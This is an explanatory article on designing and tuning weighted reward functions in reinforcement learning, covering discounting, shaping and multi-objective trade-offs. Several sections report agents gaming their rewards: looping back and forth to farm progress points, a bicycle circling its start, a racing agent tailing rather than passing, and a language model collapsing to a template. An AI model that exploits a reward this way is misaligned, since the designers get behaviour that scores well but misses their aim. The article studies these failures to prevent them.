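# Hand-Designed Reward Functions: How Weighted Terms Are Chosen and Tuned, and How They Fail in Situations Nobody Foresaw

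## What a hand-designed reward function is

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program acts, receives a number that rates what happened, and adjusts its behaviour to get higher numbers. The formula that produces these numbers is the reward function. The rules of chess nearly supply one, which gives 1 for a win and 0 for everything else. No rulebook supplies one for driving a car through traffic or making a robot walk, so someone has to write it. The result is a hand-designed reward function, which is usually a short sum. The designer lists a few things to measure, such as distance covered or a collision, and gives each a number that sets how much it counts.

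Many researchers never have to design a reward function. Roy (2024), in *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, points out that most studies report results on established benchmarks, which already include a reward, while in a real application the choice of reward becomes a major factor in success or failure. Research on autonomous driving suggests that designing a reward is hard. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, applied eight simple sanity checks to published reward functions and found that flaws were nearly universal.

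### An agent in a small world

A toy problem called Hungry-Thirsty contains all the parts. *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) sets it in a six-by-six grid with some walls, food in one corner and water in another. The learner, called the agent, can move in four directions, eat or drink. Eating works only at the food and only when the agent is not thirsty, and it keeps hunger away for one time step. Drinking works only at the water, and afterwards thirst returns with probability 0.1 at each step. The aim is to spend as many steps as possible not hungry.

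The state is the information on which the agent bases its choice. Here it consists of the agent's two coordinates, whether it is hungry, and whether it is thirsty. An action is one of the six things the agent can do. A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state, for example "when thirsty, go to the water and drink; otherwise go to the food and eat". The agent starts without a useful policy. After each action it receives a reward R(s, a, s′), which may depend on the state s, the action a and the state s′ that follows, and a learning algorithm uses these rewards to improve the policy. Singh and his co-authors used Q-learning, which estimates the total reward to expect from each pair of state and action onward. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but occasionally takes a random one to explore.

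The agent maximises the return, which is the sum of rewards over a whole run. A walk to the water earns nothing in itself and can still be the right move, because of what it makes possible later. Designers often count later rewards for less, by means of a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Knox shows with a small example in *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems* that the discount factor γ is part of the problem specification and can change which behavior is optimal. An agent must choose between a loop that repeatedly gives rewards of 1 and then 0 and a loop that repeatedly gives 0 and then 2. The first loop has the higher return when γ is below 0.5, and the second does when γ is above 0.5. The effect is large in practice. If a simulated car acts ten times a second and γ is 0.99, a reward 23 seconds ahead is weighted at a tenth of its value, and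 a collision a minute away has almost no weight.

### The task metric and the training reward

Nothing so far requires the reward to equal the designer's aim. In Hungry-Thirsty, the designer judges success by a separate measure, the number of steps the agent spends without hunger. This measure is the task metric. Singh and his co-authors call it fitness because they frame their account in evolutionary terms.

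A designer could use the metric as the reward, giving 1 for every step without hunger and 0 for every other step. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, call such rewards sparse and note that practitioners rarely use them because they can be hard to learn from. An untrained agent that starts out thirsty must, by chance, find the water, drink, cross the grid before thirst returns, and try eating in the right cell. Until it has done all of this once, every action gets a reward of 0, so the algorithm has no basis for favouring one over another. The problem is worse for a robot arm that gets 1 for lifting a cube and 0 otherwise, because random motor commands almost never lift a cube.

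Designers replace a sparse reward with a dense one, which returns an informative number at most steps. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Devidze, 2024) describes this as a teacher replacing the original reward with a new one so that the agent learns faster. One requirement is that the replacement be invariant, meaning that a policy that is best under the new reward should also be best under the original. Many different reward functions can meet that condition for the same task, so the designer can look for one that speeds up learning but can also choose badly.

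The benchmark paper *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) illustrates the difference between a task metric and a training reward with a robot that must pick up a cube and hold it at a target height for two seconds. The task metric is the rate of successful holds, so eight successes in ten attempts give 0.8. The training reward is the sum of three terms, for reaching towards the cube, lifting it and maintaining the hold. A policy that reaches, lifts and promptly drops the cube earns much of this reward but scores 0 on the metric. The paper describes the choice of reward as a trade-off between rewards that are easy to optimise but poorly aligned with the designer's intent and rewards that are well aligned but hard to optimise.

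The separation between reward and metric is less clean than the example suggests, because for many tasks nobody has written the metric down. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (Ma, Seno and colleagues, 2025) assumes that no metric is available during the search for a racing game's reward, because "success" can be too vague or too complex to define numerically. Rewards are hard to write for the same reason. Counting steps without hunger is simple, but a metric for good driving has to weigh minutes saved against collisions risked, so whoever writes it must also choose weights.

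### A sum of weighted terms

Most hand-designed reward functions share one general form:

R(s, a, s′) = w₁f₁(s, a, s′) + w₂f₂(s, a, s′) + … + wₙfₙ(s, a, s′)

Each f is a reward term, a quantity that the system can measure at every step. Each w is a weight, the number the designer multiplies that quantity by before adding it to the rest. The designer makes the weight positive to reward the quantity and negative to penalize it.

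Knox reproduces a driving reward that Isele and colleagues published in 2018 for a car that has to cross an intersection where its view is blocked. It has only three terms: a constant that counts every time step, with weight −0.01; an indicator that equals 1 upon a collision, with weight −10; and an indicator that equals 1 when the car reaches its destination, with weight +1. Without discounting, a clean crossing in 50 steps returns −0.5 + 1 = 0.5. A crash at step 50 returns −0.5 − 10 = −10.5. A car that stays at the line for 100 steps gets −1.

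Experts choose both the terms and the weights. The terms determine what can affect the reward. The intersection reward has no term for hard braking, so a run full of hard braking gets the same reward as a smooth one of the same length and outcome, just as if hard braking had a term with weight zero. The weights determine how the terms trade off against each other. In the intersection reward, one collision lowers the total as much as 1,000 time steps do, whether or not anyone thought of it that way. Some terms measure a result the designer wants, while others, called shaping rewards, encourage a way of achieving it, as the reaching term does for the cube.

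The weighted sum may have lasted because it is simple. Knox advises designers to try a linear sum first and "stubbornly try to make it work". According to *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, most reward functions that language models write are also weighted sums, and later rounds of revision mainly tune the coefficients.

### The reward design problem

If the reward need not equal the metric, then one can ask which reward is best. Singh and colleagues gave the question an exact form. In the notation that later work uses, with small changes:

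R* = arg max over R of 𝔼[F(A(R, E))]

Here E is an environment drawn at random from those in which the agent has to perform. A is the learner, and A(R, E) is the result of training it on reward R in that environment. F is the task metric, and 𝔼 is the average over the draws. The formula selects the reward whose trained agent scores best on the task metric, on average. It doesn't include the agent's own return, so making reward easier to collect doesn't in itself improve a reward function's score.

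They then solved the problem for Hungry-Thirsty by brute force, trying 3,240 reward functions that each assigned one number to every combination of hunger and thirst. For each function, they trained agents over lifetimes of 75,000 steps, with food and water in randomly chosen corners, and counted the steps on which the agent was not hungry. The table compares the best reward function they found with one that simply rewards the agent for not being hungry.

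| Condition of the agent | Paying only for the aim | Best reward found |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | 0 | −0.05 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry, thirsty | 1 | 1.0 |
| Not hungry, not thirsty | 1 | 0.5 |

Rewards of the kind in the middle column did very poorly. Even when the search allowed any two values, one for hungry and one for not hungry, the best such reward lost to many that also took account of thirst, although the metric gives no credit for water. The advantage came from the thirst penalty, the 0.04 gap between the first two rows. Every reward that beat the best one that ignored thirst had a positive penalty, but only a narrow range of penalties helped. Some rewards favored not being thirsty so strongly that agents kept their thirst quenched but ate too seldom. The bottom two rows look backwards because they give more reward for being thirsty, but the agent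 is so rarely not hungry that the researchers left those cases out of their analysis of thirst.

Rewarding the agent for relieving thirst could work better than rewarding only the aim itself because the agent had limited time to learn. Given unlimited experience, Q-learning finds the best policy for whatever reward it receives. But the metric in this experiment covered the agent's whole limited lifetime, including its early mistakes, so a reward that got it to the water sooner could produce a higher score. Later versions of the problem usually score only the finished policy. *STRIDE* (2025), a paper on humanoid robots that walk and run, defines the metric this way and adds the realistic restriction that the designer can consult it only by submitting a policy and reading the score.

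The experiment also suggests what belongs in a reward function. The agent needs water in every lifetime, but the corner where it finds water changes. According to the researchers, the best reward captures what holds across environments, and the agent learns what holds within one, such as where the water is. But the formula ranks rewards only for a given learner and a given range of environments, and it doesn't provide a way to search for the best one. Trying every combination is feasible with four numbers and a small grid, but not with a dozen real-valued weights and a long training run for each candidate. Designers therefore work mostly by trial and error, adjusting the weights after watching what the agent does.

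### What it means for a reward function to generalise

Machine learning researchers usually say that a trained model generalises when it copes with cases it has not met. Reward functions need a separate definition. Knox observes that a reward function, considered apart from any learner, ranks policies from the highest expected return to the lowest. It is aligned when this ranking matches the one that the people concerned would give. By extension, we can say that a reward function generalises to a new situation if the two rankings still match in that situation. The top of the ranking matters most because training pushes the agent towards it.

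A policy and a reward function can fail separately. In a grid where an agent should reach a goal cell as fast as possible, one designer might give a reward of −1 for every step until the goal. Another might write a table that gives, for each cell, 0 for moves that lead towards the goal and −1 for all other moves. While the goal stays put, both rewards make the shortest route the best policy. If the goal moves, an agent that learned a fixed route under the first reward walks to the wrong cell, but the reward still ranks behaviour correctly, since fewer steps to the new goal still means a higher return. Only the policy has failed, and more training in the new layout repairs it. The second reward function itself fails, because its table still rewards moves towards the old cell, so more training makes the agent better at reaching that cell instead of the new goal.

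The definition works only if people have an order of preference for the new situation, and sometimes they have never thought about it. When they do have one, it helps to ask what has changed since the designer stopped tuning.

The change may be a new layout of familiar things. In Hungry-Thirsty, the food might be five steps from the water, or fifteen. If the agent gets a small reward for every step without thirst, the trip to the food may be worth making at five steps but not at fifteen, in which case the best policy is to stay by the water and go hungry. The weights then no longer produce the right behavior, even though each term still measures the same thing.

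Retuning the weights can't fix a reward function that lacks a term for something that matters. Suppose somebody puts a vase in the corridor between food and water. No term covers vases, so knocking the vase over doesn't by itself change the return, and if the vase blocks the shortest path, knocking it over ranks higher than going around it. To penalize this, the designer has to add a term, which requires having thought of vases.

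A reward function can also fail when the learner changes but the environment stays the same. Booth and colleagues call the combination of algorithm, settings and environment in which a reward function trains a policy the "learning context". Doubling every weight doesn't change how the reward function ranks policies, but they speculate that large rewards combined with a high learning rate (the size of each correction the algorithm makes) could keep an agent from settling on a policy in the time allowed. The ranking may then be sound and the result still bad, because the learner doesn't find the highest-ranked policy. Weights tuned with one algorithm are therefore not guaranteed to work with another.

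A stronger optimiser is more likely to find the policy that earns the most reward, which is a danger when that policy isn't the one the designer wanted. Suppose that in the plain grid the reward is 1 for each move towards the goal and 0 for any other move. An agent with little training may head straight for the goal and appear to work perfectly. With more training, it can discover that stepping away and coming back earns another 1 every time, so the policy with the highest reward never reaches the goal. The formula ranked policies wrongly from the start, but the weaker agent's behaviour did not reveal the error.

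## How weighted terms combine into behaviour

Oleg Klimov wrote Lunar Lander, a small simulation that researchers use to test learning algorithms. A spacecraft starts at the top of the screen with a random push, and the agent fires its main and side engines to land it between two flags. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes the reward as a weighted sum of eight features and points out that the default weights differ vastly in scale. The table lists the weights in *lunar_lander.py*, the program that runs the simulation. The screen is 20 length units wide.

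| Feature | Weight | One unit of the feature |
|---|---|---|
| Change in distance from the pad | −100 | Half the screen's width, or half its height |
| Change in speed | −100 | 5 length units a second sideways, or 7.5 vertically |
| Change in tilt | −100 | One radian, about 57 degrees |
| Change in leg contact | +10 | One leg on the ground |
| Main engine | −0.3 | One frame at full power |
| Side engine | −0.03 | One frame at full power |
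| Crash, or leaving the screen | −100 | Once, at the end |
| Coming to rest | +100 | Once, at the end |

The first four features are changes from one frame to the next. A lander that drifts away from the pad loses as many points as it regains by coming back, so it can't collect reward by going back and forth, as the agent in the plain grid could. Without discounting, the changes over a run add up to the difference between its end and its start. The lander starts 1.41 units above the pad, so a full descent earns about 141 points whatever the route. Two legs on the ground add 20. Gymnasium's current documentation, *Lunar Lander*, states that the −100 or +100 on the last frame replaces the usual reward rather than adding to it. According to a comment in the code, the simulation's simple hand-written pilot uses about 30 points of fuel. A decent landing therefore earns roughly 141 + 20 + 100 −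 30 = 231 points, and a run counts as a solution at 200 or more.

### A weight is an exchange rate

Whether −0.3 is a heavy penalty for using the main engine depends on the other weights. Dividing one weight by another gives the rate at which the agent can trade one quantity for the other. Since 100 / 0.3 is about 333, one radian of tilt lowers the reward as much as firing the main engine for 333 frames, or almost seven seconds. If nothing else affects the reward, an agent that maximises it will fire the main engine for at most 33 frames to correct a lean of 0.1 radians.

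A term's effect depends on its units as well as its weight. The code divides horizontal distance by half the width of the screen and vertical distance by half its height, and the screen is wider than it is tall. Being one length unit away from the pad therefore subtracts 10 points if the distance is horizontal and 15 if it is vertical, although both have the same weight of −100.

OpenAI Five, which reached superhuman play at the video game Dota 2, used a much longer list of weights. In the game, two teams of five heroes try to destroy each other's base. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) lists 21 weights. A win adds 5 points and each unit of gold adds 0.006, so before any adjustment a win is worth 833 gold to a hero. But heroes become far more powerful as a game goes on, so late play would produce most of the reward and the system would learn mostly from it. To prevent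 this, OpenAI multiplied every reward except the one for winning or losing by 0.6 for each ten minutes played. After half an hour, gold counts for about a fifth of what it did at the start, and a win is worth about 3,860 gold.

The rate also depends on how many heroes receive the points. All five heroes receive the points for a win, while only the hero who gains the gold receives the points for it. OpenAI wanted the heroes to eventually share all rewards equally. Under equal sharing, a win at the start of the game is worth 4,167 gold to the team instead of 833.

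### Small charges that come often

A term's influence on the return depends on its weight, how much the quantity it measures varies, and how often it applies. A Lunar Lander run can last 1,000 frames, so firing the main engine at full power throughout would subtract 300 points, three times the penalty for a crash.

If each further step carries a penalty c and ending the run carries a one-time penalty K, an agent with no reward ahead of it does better to end the run whenever it expects more than K/c further steps. For the main engine and a crash, K/c is 333 frames. Ending the run early can be reasonable; the expert who compared landings for Muslimani and colleagues preferred a quick crash that saved fuel to a long hover before an inevitable crash. But a small per-step penalty added just to hurry the agent along can also make failing quickly the best policy.

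Discounting can reverse the comparison without any change to the weights. With a discount factor of 0.99, a penalty of 0.3 on every frame adds up to at most 0.3 / (1 − 0.99) = 30 points, so endless firing incurs a smaller total penalty than an immediate crash.

Muslimani and colleagues asked 11 practitioners to choose all eight weights. They then trained agents on each set of weights and measured how often the lander touched down with at least one leg on the pad. Five participants both rewarded the lander for approaching the pad and penalised it for using the main engine. For those five, one can work out how many frames of main-engine use would cancel the whole reward for descending to the pad.

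| Weight on distance | Weight on main engine | Frames that cancel the descent | Landings on the pad |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.4 | −0.1 | 6 | 0% |
| −1 | −0.1 | 14 | 0% |
| −2 | −0.05 | 56 | 60% |
| −10 | −0.05 | 282 | 100% |
| −2,000 | −1 | 2,820 | 99% |

The hand-written pilot needs about 100 frames. Agents trained on the three rewards below that figure did badly or moderately well, while those trained on the two above it succeeded almost every time. With only five cases, and with the participants' other weights varying too, the pattern is only suggestive. A sixth participant made the opposite mistake and gave the lander 5 points for every frame in which it fired a side engine. Twenty frames of firing then earned 100 points, as much as a safe landing, and no agent trained on this reward landed on the pad.

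### Missing terms and overlapping terms

A quantity with no term in the reward function has a weight of zero, so the agent will give up any amount of it for the smallest gain in reward.

Lunar Lander has a gap of this kind. The flags stand 0.2 units to either side of the centre, but no term in the reward depends on whether the lander is between them. A lander that settles just inside them, at 0.19, earns two points more than one that settles just outside, at 0.21. The +100 goes to any lander that comes to rest, on the pad or off it. Only the distance term gives the agent a reason to aim for the pad, so the agent has little reason to aim when that term is small. Under the weights in the first row of the table above, stopping at the edge of the pad instead of halfway to the side of the screen earns 0.12 points more, about the penalty for firing the main engine for one frame. Some of the runs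 counted as failures in that row's 0% may well have been safe landings off the pad. Another participant set every weight to zero except 1,000 for a safe landing, and the resulting agents touched down on the pad in 17% of runs.

For a while, the designers of Sony's racing agent for the game Gran Turismo rewarded it for progress around the track but not for passing. Mathewson (2024), in *The Reward Problem*, quotes them on the result. Behind a fast enough opponent, the agent learned to follow and collect its progress reward without risking a collision. Position in the race had no weight in the reward, so the agent had no reason to take a risk for it. The designers added a reward for passing.

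The opposite problem occurs when a single outcome changes several terms at once. In the OpenAI Five table, killing an enemy hero has a weight of −0.6, and a last hit, the killing blow on one of the game's minor units, has −0.16. Kills also bring gold and experience, which have their own positive weights, and OpenAI added the negative weights to reduce the total. A last hit is worth about 0.4 points with this correction and would be worth about 0.56 without it. The negative weights alone would wrongly suggest that OpenAI wanted its agents to avoid kills.

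Overlap is not harmful in itself. Lunar Lander also rewards a landing twice, with 20 points for the legs touching the ground and 100 for coming to rest, and agents learn to land. But overlapping terms are hard to adjust one at a time. If OpenAI had halved the weights on gold and experience and left the other weights unchanged, the reward for a last hit would have dropped from 0.4 points to 0.12, rather than to 0.2.

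### A balanced policy that no weights select

In some cases no weights are right, even for a designer who knows exactly what she wants. Suppose a delivery robot can follow one of three policies, which score as follows on speed and care:

| Policy | Speed | Care |
|---|---|---|
| Reckless | 10 | 0 |
| Balanced | 4 | 4 |
| Timid | 0 | 10 |

The designer wants the balanced policy. She gives care a weight w between 0 and 1, and speed a weight of 1 − w. The balanced policy then scores 4(1 − w) + 4w = 4 for every w. The reckless policy scores 10(1 − w) and the timid one 10w. These add up to 10, so at least one of them is always 5 or more, which beats the balanced policy. Using weights that add up to something other than 1 doesn't help, because it multiplies all three scores by the same factor.

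Yet neither of the other policies matches the balanced policy on one aim without doing worse on the other aim. All three are on the Pareto front, the set of policies that no alternative can improve on for one aim without a loss on another. Linear scalarisation, which turns several scores into one by a weighted sum, can reach only some points on the front. On a graph with speed on one axis and care on the other, a straight line joins the two extreme policies and passes through (5, 5). The balanced policy lies below that line, and a weighted sum never selects a point below such a line. If the policy had scored (6, 6), it would have been above the line, and any w between 0.4 and 0.6 would have selected it.

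The best policy is reckless at w = 0.49 and timid at w = 0.51, and no weight in between produces a moderate one. A designer who raises the weight on care a little at a time therefore sees no change for a long while, and then the robot stops moving. She may reasonably think that she has overshot and look for a value in between.

A robot that tossed a coin each morning to decide whether to be reckless or timid that day would average 5 on both aims, which beats the balanced policy's 4. If only long-run averages matter, the balanced policy isn't worth having. But the coin-tossing robot would score zero on one aim every day, and people who share a pavement with it may care about individual days. The weighted sum also can't reliably produce the coin-toss policy, because at w = 0.5 the two extremes and every mixture of them tie, so the learner may settle on any of these.

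### Thresholds, constraints and rankings

One remedy is to cap the score for an aim. If care is capped at 4, the timid policy's care score falls from 10 to 4, and the balanced policy wins whenever care has more than 1.5 times the weight of speed. But the designer has to know where to set the cap. With a cap of 8, the balanced policy can't win, because beating the timid policy requires speed to have more weight than care, and beating the reckless one requires the opposite.

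A curve has the same effect more gradually. OpenAI Five's reward for a hero's health is (x + 1 − (1 − x)⁴)/2, where x is health as a fraction of the maximum, with a weight of 2. A hero loses 0.56 points for the first half of its health and 1.44 for the second, so the same damage loses more reward when health is low. OpenAI set this curve once and never tuned it. In the robot example, taking the square root of each score before adding gives the extreme policies 3.16 each and the balanced one 4. The designer must choose the shape of the curve as well as a weight, and different shapes favour different policies.

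With a constraint, the designer sets a minimum for one aim and the agent maximises another. "Be as fast as possible with at least 3 for care" rules out the reckless policy and selects the balanced one over the timid one. If no policy reaches the minimum, the problem has no solution. A common way to enforce a constraint is to return to a weighted sum and adjust the weight on care, raising it while the agent falls short of the minimum and lowering it while the agent exceeds it. In this example the weight stays near the value at which the reckless and timid policies score equally, and the agent alternates between them. If it is reckless on 70% of days and timid on 30%, speed averages 7 and care averages exactly 3, so the agent meets the constraint on average but takes no care at all on the reckless days. Requiring the minimum in every run would prevent this, but that problem is harder to solve.

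Designers can also rank the aims and use a lower one only to break ties in a higher one. A ranking needs no exchange rate between aims, but it lets a gain of 0.01 on the first aim outweigh any loss on the second, so the robot is timid when care is ranked first. Scores in reinforcement learning are noisy estimates, so exact ties hardly ever occur and the lower aims may never count. Combining a ranking with a threshold avoids some of these problems. For example, "care up to 4, then speed" selects the balanced policy.

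These methods need a separate score for each aim. MO-Gymnasium's *MO-Lunar-Lander*, a version of the simulation made for this kind of research, returns four numbers at each step instead of one: the final result, the shaping reward, the main engine's fuel use and the side engine's fuel use. A designer can choose later how to combine these four, but distance, speed, tilt and leg contact are already combined in the shaping reward.

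Separate scores also complicate learning. When rewards are added together, what the agent has already earned doesn't affect what it should do next. If the total for a run is capped, past rewards do matter, because an agent that has reached the cap on care should turn to speed. The designer then has to include the running totals in the state, which makes the problem larger. A plain sum doesn't need them, which helps explain why designers accept its blind spot.

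### A heavier weight and a lower score

Even when the weights reflect what the designer wants, training may not produce it. In *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning*, Rombach, Lauer and Mehdiyev (2026) trained two fairly small language models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 14B, to turn a written description of a business procedure into a formal flowchart. Software scored each flowchart from 0 to 1 on syntax (16 rules, such as a matching join for every split), readability (15 measures of complexity) and fidelity to a reference flowchart (7 measures of similarity). The reward was a weighted average of the three scores, or −1 if the software could not turn the output into a valid flowchart.

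The model wrote four versions for each of 1,552 training descriptions. The learning algorithm compared each version's reward with the average and spread of its group's rewards, then made the versions with higher rewards more likely. The researchers then tested every trained model on 105 new descriptions.

With equal weights on syntax, readability and fidelity, a Llama model that had first learned from example flowcharts scored 0.926 for syntax. With 60% of the weight on syntax and 20% on each of the other two, it scored 0.662. It also did worse on readability and fidelity, and produced 82 valid flowcharts instead of 102. Qwen's score hardly changed, going from 0.888 to 0.881.

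The valid flowcharts of the equal-weight Llama model average 0.861 when scored with the syntax-heavy weights, while those of the model trained on these weights average 0.684. The syntax-heavy reward therefore didn't favour bad syntax. It scored the better model higher, but training with it didn't produce a model that good. The equal-weight model likewise outscored the specialised model under the specialised weights in four of the six runs that emphasised one score and started from a model trained on examples.

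Rombach and colleagues connect their result with research in which weighted sums led to solutions that were worse than others on every aim. The sum itself can't cause this, because when all the weights are positive, a policy that is better on every aim also has a higher sum. The true maximum is therefore never one of these solutions. This problem also differs from the one in the robot example, where maximizing the sum misses a policy that is worse than each rival on one aim.

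The researchers offer two explanations. One is that the heavy weight makes the ranking within each group of four depend mostly on syntax, so if the four versions hardly differ in syntax, the ranking is mostly noise. This doesn't fit the arithmetic very well, because a term that barely varies has little influence even with a large weight. Suppose the versions differ by 0.01 in syntax and by 0.05 in readability. With weights of 60% and 20%, syntax moves the reward by 0.006 and readability moves it by 0.01, so readability has more influence on the ranking. The other explanation is that all three scores depend on the structure of the same flowchart, so optimizing hard for one disrupts the others. That is plausible, but the study tested neither explanation, and the researchers acknowledge that a milder emphasis might not have failed.

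Chance is a simpler possible explanation. The researchers ran the equal-weight reward through two separate pieces of software that compute the same number. Llama scored 0.926 for syntax with one and 0.869 with the other. When they started from a Llama model that had not learned from examples, the two runs scored 0.664 and 0.839. The lower score is practically the same as the one after the collapse under the syntax-heavy reward, even though the weights here were equal. The study reports only one training run for each combination of model, starting point and reward. Its significance tests compare finished models across the test descriptions, so they can establish that two particular models differ, but not that the weights caused the difference.

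The −1 penalty for invalid output also kept Qwen's flowcharts varied, though nobody had designed it to do so. When the researchers replaced the −1 with 0, Qwen began to produce nearly the same simple flowchart for every description. This template satisfied about 12 of the 16 syntax rules and scored 0.964 for readability. Rombach and colleagues blame the reward's design because the template earns a high reward. But its three scores average 0.754, while those of the model trained with the penalty average 0.793. Here too, the formula gave the better model a higher score, but training without the penalty failed to reach it.

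They advise starting with equal weights unless there is strong evidence for something else. This is reasonable when every score runs from 0 to 1, but even then, what counts as "equal" depends on how the designer groups the measures. If each of the three scores gets a third of the weight, one of the 16 syntax rules counts for 1/48 of the reward, while one of the 7 fidelity measures counts for 1/21, more than twice as much. In Lunar Lander, where the features are on very different scales, equal weights would penalize firing the main engine for a single frame as much as crashing.

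## Terms that reward a method instead of a result

Shaping rewards encourage behavior that the designer does not want for its own sake. For example, a driving reward may include points for staying near the middle of the lane, because good drivers usually stay there and the agent can earn the points from the first second. Most of the value of a drive depends on how it ends, and after minutes or hours an algorithm can hardly tell which decisions led to that ending. Knox and colleagues observe that this difficulty makes shaping rewards very tempting.

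The standard textbooks advise against shaping terms, which reward a method instead of a result. Knox and colleagues summarise the advice as "specify how to measure outcomes, not how to achieve them", and add that Sutton and Barto, who wrote the main text on reinforcement learning, would put knowledge about good behaviour into the agent's initial policy or value estimates. The reason for the advice is that an optimiser can earn more reward from a shaping term while the overall result gets worse. If the terms are instead outcomes that matter to people, such as fuel cost and collisions, and have the right weights, a better optimiser trades one for the other only when the overall result improves.

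Knox's gridworld is a numerical example of this. Suppose the goal is five steps away and the agent can step forward and back a few times before walking there.

| Route | Steps | −1 per step | +1 per step towards the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 5 | −5 | 5 |
| 10 times forward and back, then direct | 25 | −25 | 15 |
| 100 times forward and back, then direct | 205 | −205 | 105 |

Each detour lowers the return by 2 under the first reward and raises it by 1 under the second. Only heavy discounting removes the second reward's incentive to take detours. An agent next to the goal earns 1 by entering it. If the agent steps away, returns and then enters, it earns γ + γ², which is more than 1 whenever γ is above about 0.62.

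### A bicycle and a rally car

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. At first they rewarded it for riding towards the goal and did not penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, according to a passage quoted by Klassen (2016) in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. If the goal is far off, half of each circle leads towards it. On each lap of a circle with a 20-metre radius, the bicycle gets about 40 metres closer to the goal, which earns a reward, and then moves the same distance away without penalty. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, instead describe the bicycle as circling the goal at varying distances. The distance would have to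 vary, because a bicycle that stays equally far from the goal never approaches it.

The other example is less clear-cut. Jaritz, de Charette and colleagues (2018), in *End-to-End Race Driving with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent to drive in a realistic rally game. A race has a result only at the end of the track, so they computed a reward at every frame. An earlier reward from other researchers depended on the car's speed v and on α, the angle between the car and the road. Cars trained on it slid along the guard rail, which runs parallel to the road. Jaritz and colleagues therefore subtracted the distance d from the middle of the road:

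R = v(cos α − d)

In a comparison on one track, the new reward cut collisions from 9.2 to 2.3 per kilometre and speed from 106.3 to 91.4 km/h. But the cars did not take bends on the inside, as a good racing driver would. The researchers attributed this to the network's lack of anticipation and to the car always trying to stay in the centre. The second explanation is plausible because a car driving parallel to the road at d = 0.2 earns 0.8v, so leaving the centre raises its reward only if it can then go more than 25% faster.

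Having fewer collisions may have been worth the lost speed. The reward has no term for collisions, and the distance penalty partly stands in for one. Still, the case fits Knox and colleagues' warning that shaping can speed up learning while lowering the best performance the agent can reach, and that the designer may notice only the faster learning.

### Shaping rewards that cancel out

The bicycle kept its reward for progress even after it had lost the progress. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell published a remedy in 1999. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which estimates how promising the state is. The shaping reward for moving from s to s′ is

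F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

and the agent trains on the sum of this and the base reward, the one without shaping. Over a run through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the shaping rewards add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The term γΦ(s₁) occurs once with a plus and once with a minus, and so does every later term except the last. After T steps, only γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) is left. If the run never ends, γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, the first part shrinks to nothing. If the run does end, the designer sets the potential of the final state to zero. Either way,

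shaped return = base return − Φ(s₀).

The agent's choices can't affect where it started, so shaping shifts every policy's expected return by the same amount, and the ranking of policies doesn't change.

An agent starts three steps from the goal in a corridor, with a base reward of −1 per step, γ = 0.9 and a potential equal to minus the distance to the goal. Moving from distance 3 to distance 2 earns F = 0.9 × (−2) + 3 = 1.2, and moving back earns 0.9 × (−3) + 2 = −0.7. The table compares the resulting returns with those from a flat bonus of 3 for every step towards the goal.

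| Route (distance from the goal) | Base reward | With flat bonus | With potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 2, 1, goal | −2.71 | 5.42 | 0.29 |
| 3, 2, 3, 2, 1, goal | −4.10 | 5.49 | −1.10 |
| 3, 2, 3, 2, … without end | −10.00 | 5.79 | −7.00 |

Each figure in the last column is 3 higher than the base return because Φ(s₀) = −3. The flat bonus reverses the ranking, so the endless loop comes first.

The factor γ in F is easy to forget. Suppose the cell next to the goal has a potential of 20, and the goal, as the final state, has 0. An agent that bumps against the wall of that cell forever gets a base return of −10, and one that enters the goal gets −1. Shaping with F lowers both by 20, to −30 and −21. If the designer instead uses the plain difference Φ(s′) − Φ(s), the returns are −10 and −21, so the agent never enters the goal.

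Klassen goes through the proof one action at a time. The shaped value of an action in state s is its original value minus Φ(s). The same amount is subtracted from every action available in s, so the best action stays the best. This shift is the same under any policy, so a nearly best policy also stays nearly best.

The shift depends on where a run starts. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) proves that, for runs that never end, potential shaping always preserves the order between two sets of runs only if they share the same distribution of starting states. The order can also reverse in the corridor. A direct run from distance 3 has a lower base return than one from distance 1 (−2.71 against −1) but a higher shaped return (0.29 against 0). This doesn't harm the agent, which can't choose where it starts, but it can mislead someone who compares runs by their shaped returns.

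### Other bonuses and new environments

Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that any shaping term without this form will change the best policy for at least one combination of environment and base reward.

The idea of the proof is to compare two routes an agent can take from a state s to a final state, one direct and one through another state s′. A shaping term of the potential form adds the same total on both routes. If a term isn't of that form, the totals differ for some pair of states, say by 3. One can then choose a base reward under which the route with the smaller bonus is better by 1, and adding the shaping term makes the other route better by 2.

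The flat bonus does this when the corridor has a shortcut. If an agent two cells from the goal can jump there in one step, its base return without discounting is −1 for jumping and −2 for walking. The bonus of 3 per approaching step changes these to 2 and 4, so the agent walks. With a potential equal to minus the distance, both routes gain 2, and jumping still has the higher return.

A bonus that isn't potential-based can still leave the best policies unchanged in a particular environment. If the corridor is one-way and has no shortcut, every complete run collects the flat bonus exactly three times, so the bonus can't change which run is best. *Shaping Proto-Value Functions via Rewards* (2015) states that a shaping reward keeps the best policies if and only if it is potential-based, which is too strong for a single known environment. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability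 in Reward Learning* (Skalse et al., 2022) characterises all the changes to a reward that keep the best policies in a given task.

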